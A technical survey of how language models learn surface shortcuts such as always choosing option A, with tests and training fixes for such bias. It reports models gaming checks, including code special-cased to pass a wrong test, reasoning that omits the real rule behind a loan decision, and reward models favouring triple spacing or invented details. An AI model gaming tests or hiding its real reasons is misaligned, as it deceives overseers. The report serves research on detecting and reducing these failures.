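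The same argument could explain why disclosure stops improving, since a model that can use a hint without writing about it earns no extra reward for mentioning it. The post cites work by Anthropic in which the prompt leaked the expected answer. Reinforcement learning on outcomes slightly raised the share of responses that mentioned the leak before it levelled off. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that reinforcement learning can increase a model's reliance on hints without a matching increase in disclosure.

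To test the idea, Arditi forced the trained loan model to give its recommendation immediately. If the analysis is vestigial, skipping it should make little difference:

| Condition | Recommendations that followed the nationality rule |
|---|---|
| With written analysis | 99.5% |
| Without it, original prompt | 73.6% |
| Without it, prompt that asks only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

The post concludes that the model can do the work internally most of the time, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That reading is a little generous, because half of the applicants are Canadian and guessing would score 50%. A model that applied the rule to 47% of applications and guessed on the rest would score about 73.6%, and one that applied it to 63% would score about 81.3%. The model clearly doesn't need the analysis on many applications, but the test doesn't rule out that the analysis helps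 on the others.

An earlier test by Arditi and colleagues also suggests that the analysis has some effect on the recommendation. They took 1,200 responses that never mentioned nationality, changed the nationality in the application and kept the analysis as it was. If the model based its recommendations directly on the application, nearly all of them should have flipped, but about 85% stayed the same. The analysis evidently led the model to its recommendation without naming the criterion, much as phrases like "relatively small loan" or "significant portion of income" would lead any reader to the same one.

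Readers of the post disagreed about how much weight this deserves. One argued that the model decides when it sees the nationality, writes excuses for the decision, and then reads the decision back from the excuses because that is convenient. On this view, the dependence on the written analysis is fragile, and longer or more varied training would replace it with a direct link to nationality. Follow-up tests fit at least part of this account. When the model was free to add to the unchanged analysis, 75% of recommendations stayed the same, and in one case a single extra sentence reversed the decision. When Arditi deleted the second half of the analysis and let the model finish it, only about 37% stayed the same, and the model usually returned to the rule.

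"Vestigial" only partly describes the loan model's analysis, which omitted the reason for the decision but still influenced the recommendation. The biased maths models, by contrast, often produced correct working that had no influence on the letter they chose. This may be because loan applications leave more room for judgement than arithmetic does. A model can describe a $1,090 deficit as trivial or as alarming, but it can't easily make $11 minus $9 come to $3. If so, rationalization should be more common in essays, advice and hiring decisions, where readers are least able to catch it.

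Vestigial reasoning also depends on training that doesn't penalize length. A commenter objected that a length penalty would remove most of it, and the post accepts this but warns that the model might learn to pack hidden information into fewer words. In the loan task, the model would probably stop writing any analysis under such a penalty. The argument doesn't apply in the same way to problems that a model can't solve without writing out intermediate steps, although a model might still write twenty steps where it needs only four.

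### When the answers are correct but the reasoning is not innocent

The context-distillation experiment mentioned earlier, in which training on correct answers made cheating more common, suggests that phrases with no effect on a graded answer can still affect what a model does later. The experiment used supervised training, in which the model learned to imitate selected responses.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems along with some tests, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass every test was to cheat by adding a special case for the wrong one. They then built the training set in four steps:

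1. They added a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. With this prompt, it cheated in 28% of its responses.
2. They sampled ten responses per problem and looked for one without cheating.
3. They filtered out any remaining cheats, using a language model as a judge and then checking by hand. This left 146 examples.
4. They trained the model on these honest responses, but without the system prompt that had encouraged cheating.

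The trained model cheated more than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the encouraging prompt during training, the same honest responses reduced cheating.

The reasoning in the honest responses offers a likely explanation. Half of these responses mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. In one response, the model considered using conditionals to get around the incorrect tests, then decided to write the correct function first and never added the workaround. The final code was correct, but the training set still taught the model to think about getting around tests when nobody had asked it to. Most of the reasoning was less suspicious. In a random sample of ten responses, the researchers considered two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

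Another possibility is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data generated by a closely related model, even if the data seem unrelated to the trait. This effect should largely disappear when a different base model learns from the same responses. When the researchers trained other models on those responses, cheating also increased in GPT-4o. It fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a great deal before this training, but it stayed higher than when the researchers left the encouraging prompt in the training data. Subliminal learning therefore can't be the whole cause, though it may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

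Several commenters questioned the filtering. One suggested that it had kept mainly problems that are hard to cheat on, where the closest a model can get to cheating is to talk about it. Sampling ten responses per problem reduces this concern, because even a problem on which the model cheats 90% of the time has about a 65% chance of yielding at least one honest response. Others doubted the judge's accuracy, and the researchers did find and remove two or three cheats it had missed. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge because the model chose between an honest solution and a cheating one.

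A harder objection to answer is that one of the comparisons did not treat the prompt the same way in both cases. The researchers reported that their honest training set produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on only cheating responses. But the ordinary training kept the prompt encouraging cheating, so the model could learn to cheat when told to rather than in general. When the prompt was removed in both cases, the cheating responses had the stronger effect. This makes the reported comparison less striking, but the honest responses still increased cheating once the prompt was removed.

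The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the reasoning. The researchers agreed with commenters that it would be valuable to train a model on the same code with the reasoning removed. If cheating no longer rose, the reasoning would be the cause. The researchers also consider it almost certain that this mechanism is not why leading models cheat today.

A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, replaced the prompt before each update throughout training. Generating responses with a prompt that encouraged misbehaviour, then updating on them without that encouragement, again strongly induced misbehaviour, while an appropriate contrast in the other direction reduced it. The prompt used to generate a response can therefore affect what the model learns even when the response passes every check on its final answer. On the always-A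 questions, a filter that checks only final answers would keep every response that chose A, including any in which the model wrote that it was choosing A because the answer is always A.

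## Test designs that detect and measure the bias

A model's written reasoning often leaves out the rule it follows, so testers have to infer the rule from the answers it gives in different situations. Nine designs can help. The first ones establish whether there is a bias and what causes it, and the later ones show how it develops and spreads:

| Design | What it can establish | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
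| Shuffled test set | Whether the model favours a position when position no longer predicts the answer | Blaming training for a preference the model already had |
| Control trained on shuffled questions | Whether the confounded training set caused the bias | Comparing a single run of each kind |
| Same question with and without the cue | Whether the cue itself changes what the model does | Ignoring the effect that any added text can have |
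| All orderings of the same options | How often order changes an answer, and which letters gain | Mistaking random changes for a position bias |
| Swapping content between positions | Whether the model prefers a position or what the option says | Relying on one prompt |
| Accuracy split by correct position | Whether the model still solves problems whose answer lies elsewhere | Splitting a small test into tiny groups |
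| A range of correlation strengths | How reliable a feature must be before the model adopts it | Applying one feature's threshold to another |
| Checkpoints during training | When the bias appears | Validating on questions with the same flaw |
| Questions from other fields | How far the habit spreads | Reading precise rates from a few questions |

### Shuffled questions and a control model

On a test set with shuffled answer options, a model that relies on position loses accuracy and favours one letter. Testers need to measure both accuracy and how often the model picks option A. Low accuracy alone could mean that the model is bad at maths, and a low option-A rate alone doesn't show that training left the model unbiased, because a model that always answers D also never picks A.

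Comparing accuracy before and after shuffling the answer choices can miss a bias toward one letter. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of models on the American law-school admission test, made this comparison with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that a model gets right in one version and wrong in the other. If the original answers are spread evenly over four letters, a model that always picks A scores about 25% on both versions, and the test detects no difference. The study also checked whether models chose the letters equally often, which would reveal this bias.

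The published order of a benchmark's answer options isn't a neutral baseline. *ABCD* (2026) found that many models scored highest on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, when the options were in their original order. Even small changes in the correct answer's position lowered their scores substantially. The paper attributes this to reliance on position, though the models may also have seen the questions in that order during pretraining.

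Shuffling the order of the options does not control for features that move with an option, such as its length. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that models that read both images and text tend to choose longer options when the choice is difficult. Detecting this bias requires a test in which the correct option is the shorter one. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* used a broader test on 27 models and 15 benchmarks, comparing answers from models that saw the options before reasoning with answers from models that saw no options. Reasoning models were especially good at using the options to find the answer, for example by working backwards from them.

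A shuffled test can't show where a bias came from, and small models are often sensitive to order even without biased training. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, gave two small Qwen3 models 1,200 questions, each in eight orders. The 0.6-billion-parameter model changed its answer at least once on 77% of the questions, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 55%. A control copy of the model, trained on shuffled questions, shows how much of this sensitivity would exist anyway. Researchers can attribute the rest to the confounded training set only if both copies had the same questions, rewards and number of training steps.

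### Changing one thing about the same question

In their tag experiments, Yang and colleagues compared the same question with and without a cue. Subtracting the change the cue produces in the control from the change it produces in the trained agent gives a better estimate of what training added. The subtraction barely changes the large estimated effect of the web-index tag, but it removes most of the script line's apparent effect on Python use. Adding a meaningless tag of the same length would also help check whether the agent reacts to any unfamiliar text at the start of a prompt.

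Testers can't remove option position from a multiple-choice question, because every option has to go somewhere, so they show each question in several orders. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations put every option in every position once. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025) compared small sets of orders with the full set for ten models on 17 tasks. Rotations predicted very well how often answers changed across all orders, while two random orders were much less reliable.

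Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show how to analyse the results. Their *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the model chooses a different option in at least one rotation. If the model stays with the same option, right or wrong, its four answers fall once on each letter. Only questions with changing answers can therefore make the overall distribution of letters uneven. Their *positional skew* is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among those changing answers, and it is related to the standard deviation for all answers by

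$$\text{overall unevenness} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

A model with a flip rate of 0.8 and a skew of 0.1 gets the same overall figure, 0.08, as a model with a flip rate of 0.2 and a skew of 0.4. The first model often changes its answer, with only a mild lean towards some letters, while the second rarely changes its answer but leans strongly when it does.

The flip rate alone can't distinguish a position habit from guessing. A model that always answers A has a flip rate of 100% and a skew of 0.43, the maximum for four options. A model that guesses at random has a flip rate of about 98% and a skew of roughly zero. Khan and colleagues produced a real example by degrading the smaller Qwen3 model in two ways, rounding its weights heavily or adding random noise of the same size. Both versions gave different answers in about 75% of the pairs of orders, but making the letters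 even would have required changing 62% of the rounded model's answers and only 24% of the noisy model's.

Reporting only the average over all option orders can also hide position bias. In one question about what to have at home during a power failure, a less heavily rounded version of the model answered A every time as the options were rotated through all four positions. When Khan and colleagues averaged each option's probability across the rotations, the correct one, flashlights and extra batteries, scored highest at 0.38, and the runner-up scored 0.24. Averaging is useful, though, for finding out whether a model still has the relevant knowledge.

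Goliakova and colleagues propose a stricter score, *worst accuracy*, which counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every order tested. Over four rotations, a model that always answers A has an average accuracy of 25% and a worst accuracy of zero. A model that knows a quarter of the answers and chooses the same wrong answer in every order for each of the remaining questions scores 25% on both.

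High accuracy makes a bias hard to detect. Ok and colleagues point out that when a model's answer to a question changes, at least one of its answers is wrong, so a model that is right 97% of the time on four-option questions can have a flip rate of at most 12%. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tested four commercial models on five MMLU subjects and could detect position bias only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Tamba argues that failing to find bias above that range means it can't be measured, not that it is absent. The lower limit applies to mild preferences, since the habit of always answering A is obvious in models that score 26%. To detect bias in a strong current model, testers would need questions hard enough to make its answers uncertain.

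Swapping the text of the options distinguishes a preference for a position from a preference for an answer, as it did for the career prompt in the always-A experiment. To distinguish a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first place, testers can list the options in the order D, C, B, A. A model that prefers the letter would then choose A, the last option, and a model that prefers the first place would choose D.

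Swaps also have to cover every position, since models differ in which positions they favour. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found such differences among models that grade responses by choosing from a list of scores. It compared ten judgements per response using a rotated list with ten using a fixed order. Rotation improved agreement with human graders in 8 of 12 comparisons and never detectably reduced it, with the clear gains coming from the most biased models.

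### Accuracy by position and the share of answers that follow the rule

With a control available, testers can estimate how many of a biased model's answers come from the surface rule. The following mixture calculation was devised for this report. Suppose a share $s$ of the answers follows "always A" and the model answers the remaining questions just as the control would. If $q$ is the control's option-A rate and $a$ its accuracy, then on a test with evenly spread answers

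$$\text{option-A rate} = s + (1-s)\,q$$

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{s}{4} + (1-s)\,a$$

The first equation gives $s$, and the second then predicts an accuracy that played no part in the estimate. For the two models that changed most in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the predictions are close:

| Model | Observed option-A rate | Estimated *s* | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
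| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.256 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The good fit supports the mixture less than it seems to, because a high option-A rate by itself limits accuracy to a narrow range, between 19% and 31% at Llama's rate and between 24% and 26% at Qwen's. On this estimate, about 11 of Llama's 135 answers and 2 of Qwen's did not follow the rule, which is too few to tell whether the models had kept the control's ability to solve problems.

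The calculation also assumes that the model applies the rule to easy and hard questions alike. A model might instead use it only where it can't find the answer, which is where the rule earns extra reward in training. Suppose the control is right on 80% of questions, wherever the answer is. The table compares two biased models that each follow "always A" on a fifth of the questions, one on a random fifth and the other on exactly the questions that the control gets wrong:

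| Model | Option-A rate | Accuracy when A is correct | Accuracy when another letter is correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Rule on a random fifth | 40% | 84% | 64% | 69% |
| Rule only on unsolved questions | 40% | 100% | 80% | 85% |

The model in the last row has learned a surface rule but still scores higher than the control on shuffled questions, because always guessing A turns a quarter of the wrong answers into right ones. A developer who tracked only accuracy would mistake this for progress. The mixture calculation gives $s$ = 0.2 for both biased models and predicts an accuracy of 69%, so an observed accuracy of 85% would show that the calculation's assumption was wrong.

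In both biased models, accuracy is 20 points higher when A is correct, and this gap equals the share of questions on which they follow the rule. Accuracy when another letter is correct shows whether the rule has replaced problem-solving. But A is the correct answer to only about 34 of the 135 questions, and those questions may happen to be easier. For the random-fifth model, chance alone would typically move the gap by about 8 points. Rotating the options removes differences in difficulty because the same questions then appear with the answer in every position.

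These averages don't distinguish a model that follows the rule every time on a fifth of the questions from one that follows it a fifth of the time on every question. Testers can tell the two apart by sampling several answers to each question in the same order.

### Correlation strengths, checkpoints and other subjects

Mishra and colleagues tested only a perfect correlation between A and the right answer. Training separate copies with A correct on, for example, 25%, 40%, 55%, 70%, 85% and 100% of the questions would show whether the habit of choosing A grows gradually or appears suddenly. If only the correlation changes and the option-A rate rises with it, that is also stronger evidence of causation than a single comparison. Each level needs several runs, since one unlucky run can look like a threshold. Any threshold would be specific to the feature, the model and the length of training.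 With 1,266 questions, a 99% correlation leaves only about 13 that contradict the rule, while a larger set would have more at the same correlation.

Testing checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, shows when a bias appears. Mishra and colleagues recorded the first checkpoint at which a model chose option A on an average of at least 75% of shuffled validation questions. If the correct answer had always been A, the bias would have looked like rising accuracy. In a staged training run, the timing can also suggest which stage to investigate. Checkpoints from one run aren't independent evidence, because each starts with the biases of the one before.

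Testing on questions from other fields shows whether the model has learned a habit for one kind of problem or for multiple-choice questions in general. On the 50 MMLU questions, biased copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72–80% of the time, and control copies did so 24–32% of the time. That difference is large enough to overcome most objections to the small test, but smaller differences would not be, partly because the correct answers may not be evenly spread across the four options. With 50 correct answers placed at random, the number at A typically differs from the expected 12.5 by about three, so an unbiased model that knows every answer could easily choose A 31% of the time.

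Unreadable answers can also distort the measurement. Mishra and colleagues left Qwen2.5-0.5B out of the MMLU results because most of its responses did not follow the required format. Leaving the model out was reasonable, but dropping only its unreadable responses could inflate the share of A answers if the model follows the format more often when it answers A.

### Sampling error and training seeds

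The standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves a measured rate. For an unbiased model with a true option-A rate of $p$ = 0.25 on $n$ questions, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 135 questions the standard error is about 0.037, so an observed rate of 0.35 is about 2.7 standard errors above 0.25 and unlikely to be chance. With 50 questions the same rate is only about 1.6 standard errors above 0.25, which could easily be chance. If the 0.25 is itself measured from a control on another 135 questions, the difference is only about 1.8 standard errors. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers question by question usually recovers some of the lost precision.

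Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, so the LSAT study also used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than 2 percentage points. If shuffling changes whether a model is right on 10% of the questions, with as many gains as losses, a standard equivalence test needs nearly 700 questions to rule out a 2-point difference.

Testing a trained model on more questions makes the estimate for that model more precise, but it doesn't show what would happen if the developers trained it again. Suppose the true option-A rate averages 50% across runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Estimating that average from one run tested on 135 questions gives a standard error of 10.9 points. Testing the same run on 10,000 questions lowers the error only to 10.0 points, while testing six runs on 135 different questions each lowers it to 4.4.

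In the always-A experiment, the measured rate of reasoning-answer decoupling varied widely between seeds. For the biased Llama 3.1-8B, an automated check found an average rate of 0.156, with a standard deviation of 0.111 between seeds. Sampling 135 questions would by itself produce a standard error of only about 0.03. With three seeds, a conventional 95% interval for the average runs from zero to about 0.43. The three runs show that decoupling can occur in this model, but they indicate only roughly how often.

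### Whether longer reasoning changes position bias

Many developers test with short answers because they are cheap, then deploy the model with long reasoning. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that this can give the wrong picture. It estimated how strongly position affected four models' choices, first without written reasoning and then with it:

| Model | Position bias without reasoning | Position bias with reasoning |
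|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 |

The estimate grew in magnitude in all four models and changed direction in one. The paper suggests that models may use reasoning to rationalise a preference for a position instead of correcting it. However, reasoning also generally made the models' choices less random, which may account for part of the increase. The paper only compares models with reasoning on and off, so it doesn't show that bias keeps growing as reasoning gets longer.

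Other results are mixed. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* found that step-by-step prompting reduced the bias in nearly all the models it tested. It also reports that reasoning models' performance varies less with where the relevant document appears in a long prompt. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) studied human-like cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. The reasoning model was not less biased than its non-reasoning counterpart in any of the four model families, but the average difference was small and could have been chance. These studies measured different biases on different tasks, so they don't strictly contradict one another, but they make it unsafe to assume that reasoning will remove a position bias.

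Comparing a model's short and long responses can't establish whether longer reasoning reduces the bias, because the bias can itself affect response length. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) compared reasoning models' quick guesses with their later reasoning and found that the models wrote at least 21% more when the two were further apart. A model biased toward option A could guess A first, then write more when the problem supported a different answer. In *Tampered ML* (2026), where models had to tell an original research design from a flawed version, several models thought for longer and were less confident when the original came second. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with less bias in most models, but warned against treating this link as causal. It also found that models reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that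 conflicted with their values.

To find the effect of reasoning length, testers have to set it themselves, for example by running each rotation of each question with both a short and a long reasoning budget. A developer who only wants to know whether a particular product is biased can simply run the rotations with the reasoning settings users will get.

### Searching for features nobody has thought of

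All nine designs need a suspect, such as position or a tag. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models look for suspects instead. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, on prompts about 20 topics. The search went through these steps:

1. Six language models answered the prompts and the reward model scored the answers.
2. Another language model saw several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposed features that were more common in the high-scoring ones. The researchers did not tell it that they were looking for biases.
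3. A language model rewrote answers to add one proposed feature and change as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scored both versions, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged which was better.
5. The search kept features that raised the reward but made the answer worse in the judge's view, generated variations on them and tested those in turn.

The search produced 17 candidate features, from 7 of the 20 topics, for a final test on new prompts. Ten passed because the reward model significantly preferred them and the judge significantly disliked them. One was putting three spaces between words. On questions about politics, triple spacing raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on which model did the rewriting, while the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 2% of the time. The search had started from a typo in one sampled answer, then tried repeated words,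 which lowered the reward, and then extra spaces. The reward model also gave higher scores to answers with invented details about events that never happened.

The size and direction of the bias depend on both the topic and the feature. Triple spacing raised the reward by 2.37 points on prompts about conspiracy theories and lowered it by 3.68 on requests for workplace emails. Lists made almost no difference across a broad mixture of prompts but raised the reward by 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides. A test that averaged over all topics could miss these effects.

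Testing hundreds of features will produce some false positives by chance, so the researchers used stricter significance thresholds and new prompts for the later tests. Rewriting can also produce false positives by changing more than the intended feature. When the feature was long, multi-sentence bullet points in TikTok ideas, one rewriting model's edits raised the reward by 6.37 points, while the other two models' edits raised it by only 0.27 and 0.99. The first model had probably changed something else. The researchers rejected this candidate because they required an effect to appear with at least two of the three rewriting models.

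The judge can be wrong too. One of the ten confirmed biases was toward suggesting that a believer in a conspiracy theory see a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress. The judge usually preferred answers without this advice, but some people would consider it helpful. The search finds disagreements between a reward model and a judge, and someone has to decide which is right.

The search can also miss biases. The researchers planted known preferences in a reward model and checked whether the first round of proposals included them. It did so most often when some of the sampled answers had the feature and others did not, although each condition had only ten trials. The search found candidates in seven of the 20 topics, but the researchers don't assume the other 13 are free of bias. Not every bias in a reward model reaches the policy, because training can't reinforce a feature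 that the policy never writes. For example, none of the original answers checked for triple spaces contained them.

On the always-A questions, a search of this kind would have to examine the trained model, because the checker itself is not biased. A language model could compare the questions on which the biased copy and its control give different answers, propose features that might explain the difference, and then change those features one at a time. It would probably find the letter A quickly. Finding a subtler feature would require test questions in which that feature varies, and a test set from the same source as the training questions may not contain any.

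## Training changes that reduce the bias

Tests can show that a model relies on position or a tag, but removing the habit means changing the training. The remedies differ in which part of training they change and in what developers have to know beforehand:

| Remedy | What it changes | What developers have to know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the options | Training questions | That position might predict the answer |
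| Balancing cues | Training questions, usually with a change to the reward | Which cue to balance |
| Minimax-regret training | Choice of training situations | How to generate situations in which the surface rule fails |
| Permutation-aware GRPO | Reward and advantage | That order should not affect the answer |
| Answer-consistent training | Reward | That order should not affect the answer |
| Consistency training | Training target | Which cue the model should ignore |

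### Breaking the correlation in the training questions

If developers shuffle the options, "always A" earns only 0.25 on average. In the two-mode model of the always-A questions, where $p$ is the share of rollouts that use the shortcut and $a$ is the solver's accuracy, the slope of the reward changes from $p(1-p)(1-a)$ to

$$p(1-p)\left(\tfrac{1}{4}-a\right)$$

For a solver that is right 67% of the time and a shortcut used on 5% of rollouts, the slope goes from about +0.016 to −0.020, so training now suppresses the shortcut. The slope is negative for any solver that does better than random guessing.

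Shuffling the answer options takes a few lines of code and no extra rollouts. Developers have to update the answer key to match and skip questions whose options refer to one another, such as "both A and B". Shuffling doesn't remove correlations between correctness and features that move with an option, such as its length.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, applied the same idea to cues in the prompt. They added claims such as "90% of people choose X" to exam questions, and X was the correct answer half the time. This makes the claim uninformative only when there are two options, as in their tests. With four options, a random guess is right only a quarter of the time, so a model would gain by following the claim whenever it didn't know the answer.

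Balanced claims had little effect alone. The researchers also penalised the model, Qwen3-4B, for following a wrong claim and gave it a bonus for answering correctly despite one. Training with this extra reward raised the share of answers that stayed the same when a wrong claim appeared from 63.6% to 80.0%. Without it, the share rose only to 65.8%. Breaking a correlation stops training from reinforcing a habit, but it may do little to remove a habit the model already has. The always-A models' incomplete recovery after training on shuffled questions also suggests this.

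Using only wrong claims in training backfired. The model resisted wrong claims slightly better, at 84.2%, but when the claim was right, the share of answers that stayed the same fell from 90.4% to 71.2%. The model had apparently learned to distrust any answer attributed to the majority, which is another surface rule.

### Training where the two goals diverge

Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who proved that ordinary training can stop on a policy with the wrong goal, propose a remedy that doesn't require anyone to name that goal. It relies on *regret*, the gap between the best expected reward anyone could earn in a situation and what the policy earns there. Write $\theta$ for the situation and $V$ for the expected reward:

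$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed collection of situations. In *minimax-regret training*, an adversary keeps choosing the mixture of situations $\Lambda$ with the highest regret, and the policy learns to make that worst case as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\; G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

If the correct answer is A on 99% of questions, a policy that always answers A has a regret of 0 on those questions and 1 on the rest, so the adversary would select only questions whose answer isn't A.

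The guarantee holds because a policy that can see the whole situation could in principle act optimally in every situation, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of situations, including the one it meets after deployment. The adversary looks for high regret instead of low reward because every policy gets a low reward on an impossible task, and a policy would learn nothing from training on it.

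The researchers tested the idea in three maze games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so going to that corner works almost as well as looking for the cheese. In another, the cheese usually lies on a dish. In the third, the mouse uses keys to open chests, and because keys are scarce in most training levels, it can learn to collect more of them than it needs.

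Ordinary training generalised correctly only if the two goals diverged in about 10% of the levels in the corner and key games, or about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly when the goals diverged in 1% of levels. The strongest method also made edited copies of high-regret levels and calculated the best possible score exactly. It generalised well in all three games even when the goals diverged in one level in 100,000.

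Without an exact calculation of the best possible score, the same method had to estimate it from the agent's past results, and it did worse than ordinary training in the key game. The agent had rarely scored well on the levels that mattered, so the method underestimated regret on those levels and the adversary did not select them.

Estimating regret would be a problem for language models too. A maths question with a correct key has a known best score of 1, but a question with an error in its key would appear to have high regret, so the adversary would keep choosing it. The method also assumes a reliable reward in the rare situations, which preference data may not provide.

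The adversary can also choose only among situations that somebody can generate. When the goals never diverged in the original levels, the editing method worked only if its edits could make them diverge, for example by moving the cheese. On the always-A questions, the equivalent edit is to move the correct answer, and a team that thought of this could simply shuffle the options instead. GRPO adds another difficulty, because a model that habitually chooses A has its highest regret on questions where every rollout is wrong, and those groups of rollouts produce no update.

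### Comparing rollouts across orderings

Permutation-aware GRPO gets an update even from such a model. Ordinary GRPO compares rollouts only with others for the same ordering of the options. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, put several orderings of a question into one group. For four options they use the four rotations and the reverse order. The advantage of rollout $i$ under ordering $t$ is

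$$A^{(t,i)} = \frac{r^{(t,i)} - \mu_G}{\sigma_G}$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over all orderings together.

Suppose, in an example not taken from the paper, that a model picks A in every rollout and the correct option comes first in one of the five orderings. Ordinary GRPO makes no update, because all the rewards within each ordering's group are the same. In the joint group, a fifth of the rollouts earn +1 for a correct answer and the rest earn −1, so the mean is −0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8. The correct rollouts get an advantage of +2 and the others −0.5. Training then makes A more likely where it is correct and less likely elsewhere, while the effects on the model's general preference for the letter A roughly cancel.

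Zheng and colleagues also reward consistency. Apart from small terms for length and format, the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{con}}$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. $r_{\text{con}}$ is +1 if the rollout's chosen option was the single most common choice across all the orderings, and −1 otherwise. $\lambda$ is set to 1.

The consistency reward can work against the correct answer when a model has a strong position habit. In the example, the reverse order and one of the rotations both put the originally last option first, so a model that always picks A chooses that option most often. If that option is wrong, choosing it earns −1 + 1 = 0. Choosing the correct option, which the model did less often, earns +1 − 1 = 0, so the consistency reward cancels the benefit of being right. It should help more once a model already chooses the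 correct option in most orderings.

The researchers tested three models on four sets of judging tasks, in which a model picks the better of two responses, and three sets of multiple-choice questions. They ran each item in every possible order. Consistency on the judging tasks is the share of pairs where the model picks the same response both ways round. On the multiple-choice questions, it is the share of the 24 orders in which the model gives its most common answer. For Llama 3.1-8B the results were:

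| Benchmark | Consistency before training | After ordinary GRPO | After permutation-aware GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (judging) | 25.2% | 80.6% | 88.0% |
| JudgeBench (judging) | 34.8% | 56.1% | 58.3% |
| PreferenceBench (judging) | 22.6% | 85.1% | 87.2% |
| RewardBench (judging) | 31.5% | 76.9% | 82.7% |
| GPQA | 40.0% | 55.6% | 57.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.5% | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| TinyMMLU | 68.9% | 77.9% | 81.9% |

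Averaged over the seven rows, ordinary GRPO raised consistency by about 31 points, and the permutation-aware version added about 3 more. Ordinary GRPO treats each ordering as a separate question, so most of the gain seems to come from rewarding correct answers rather than from any special treatment of order. The permutation-aware version made a bigger difference for Qwen3-8B on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where the model's most common answer was right on 43.8% of questions after ordinary GRPO and 56.7% after the permutation-aware version. On JudgeBench, though, Qwen3-32B was 2 points less accurate with the permutation-aware version than with ordinary GRPO.

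In training, an option's letter and position always changed together, and the models' robustness partly depended on this. On PreferenceBench, the trained Llama was 87.2% consistent when both changed, 62.8% when only the letters changed, and 66.9% when only the order changed.

### Making the answer follow from the reasoning

A model can give consistent answers that don't follow from its own reasoning. In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed a reward to address this problem in models that answer questions about images and videos. They found that in one such model, 18.4% of responses on the MMVU video benchmark combined correct reasoning with a wrong answer.

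Their method adds three steps to each rollout:

1. The model writes its reasoning and chooses an option, as usual.
2. The training program shuffles the options, gives the model its original reasoning again and asks for a second answer.
3. The program adds a bonus that depends on both answers.

| First and second answers | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 1 |
| One correct, one wrong | 0.9 |
| Both wrong, same option content | 0.3 |
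| Both wrong, different content | 0 |

Shuffling the answer options while keeping the reasoning fixed targets decoupling because the model must use the reasoning to pick the same content again. If the reasoning in the juice-box question ends at $2, a model that uses it will pick $2 wherever that option has moved, while a model that picks A regardless will usually give a different answer.

On the always-A questions, such a model would get its first answer right but its second right only a quarter of the time. Its average bonus would be 0.925, compared with 1 for a model that follows correct reasoning. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The gap is small, but if every first answer in a group is right, little else in the reward varies, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the gap.

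Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 9,200 image and video questions, starting from a version that had learned to imitate written reasoning:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary GRPO | Answer-consistent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matches reasoning, MathVista | 85.2% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| Answer matches reasoning, MMVU | 82.3% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Same answer after shuffling, MMVU | 31.4% | 49.8% | 74.6% |
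| Same answer after shuffling, VideoMME | 12.5% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
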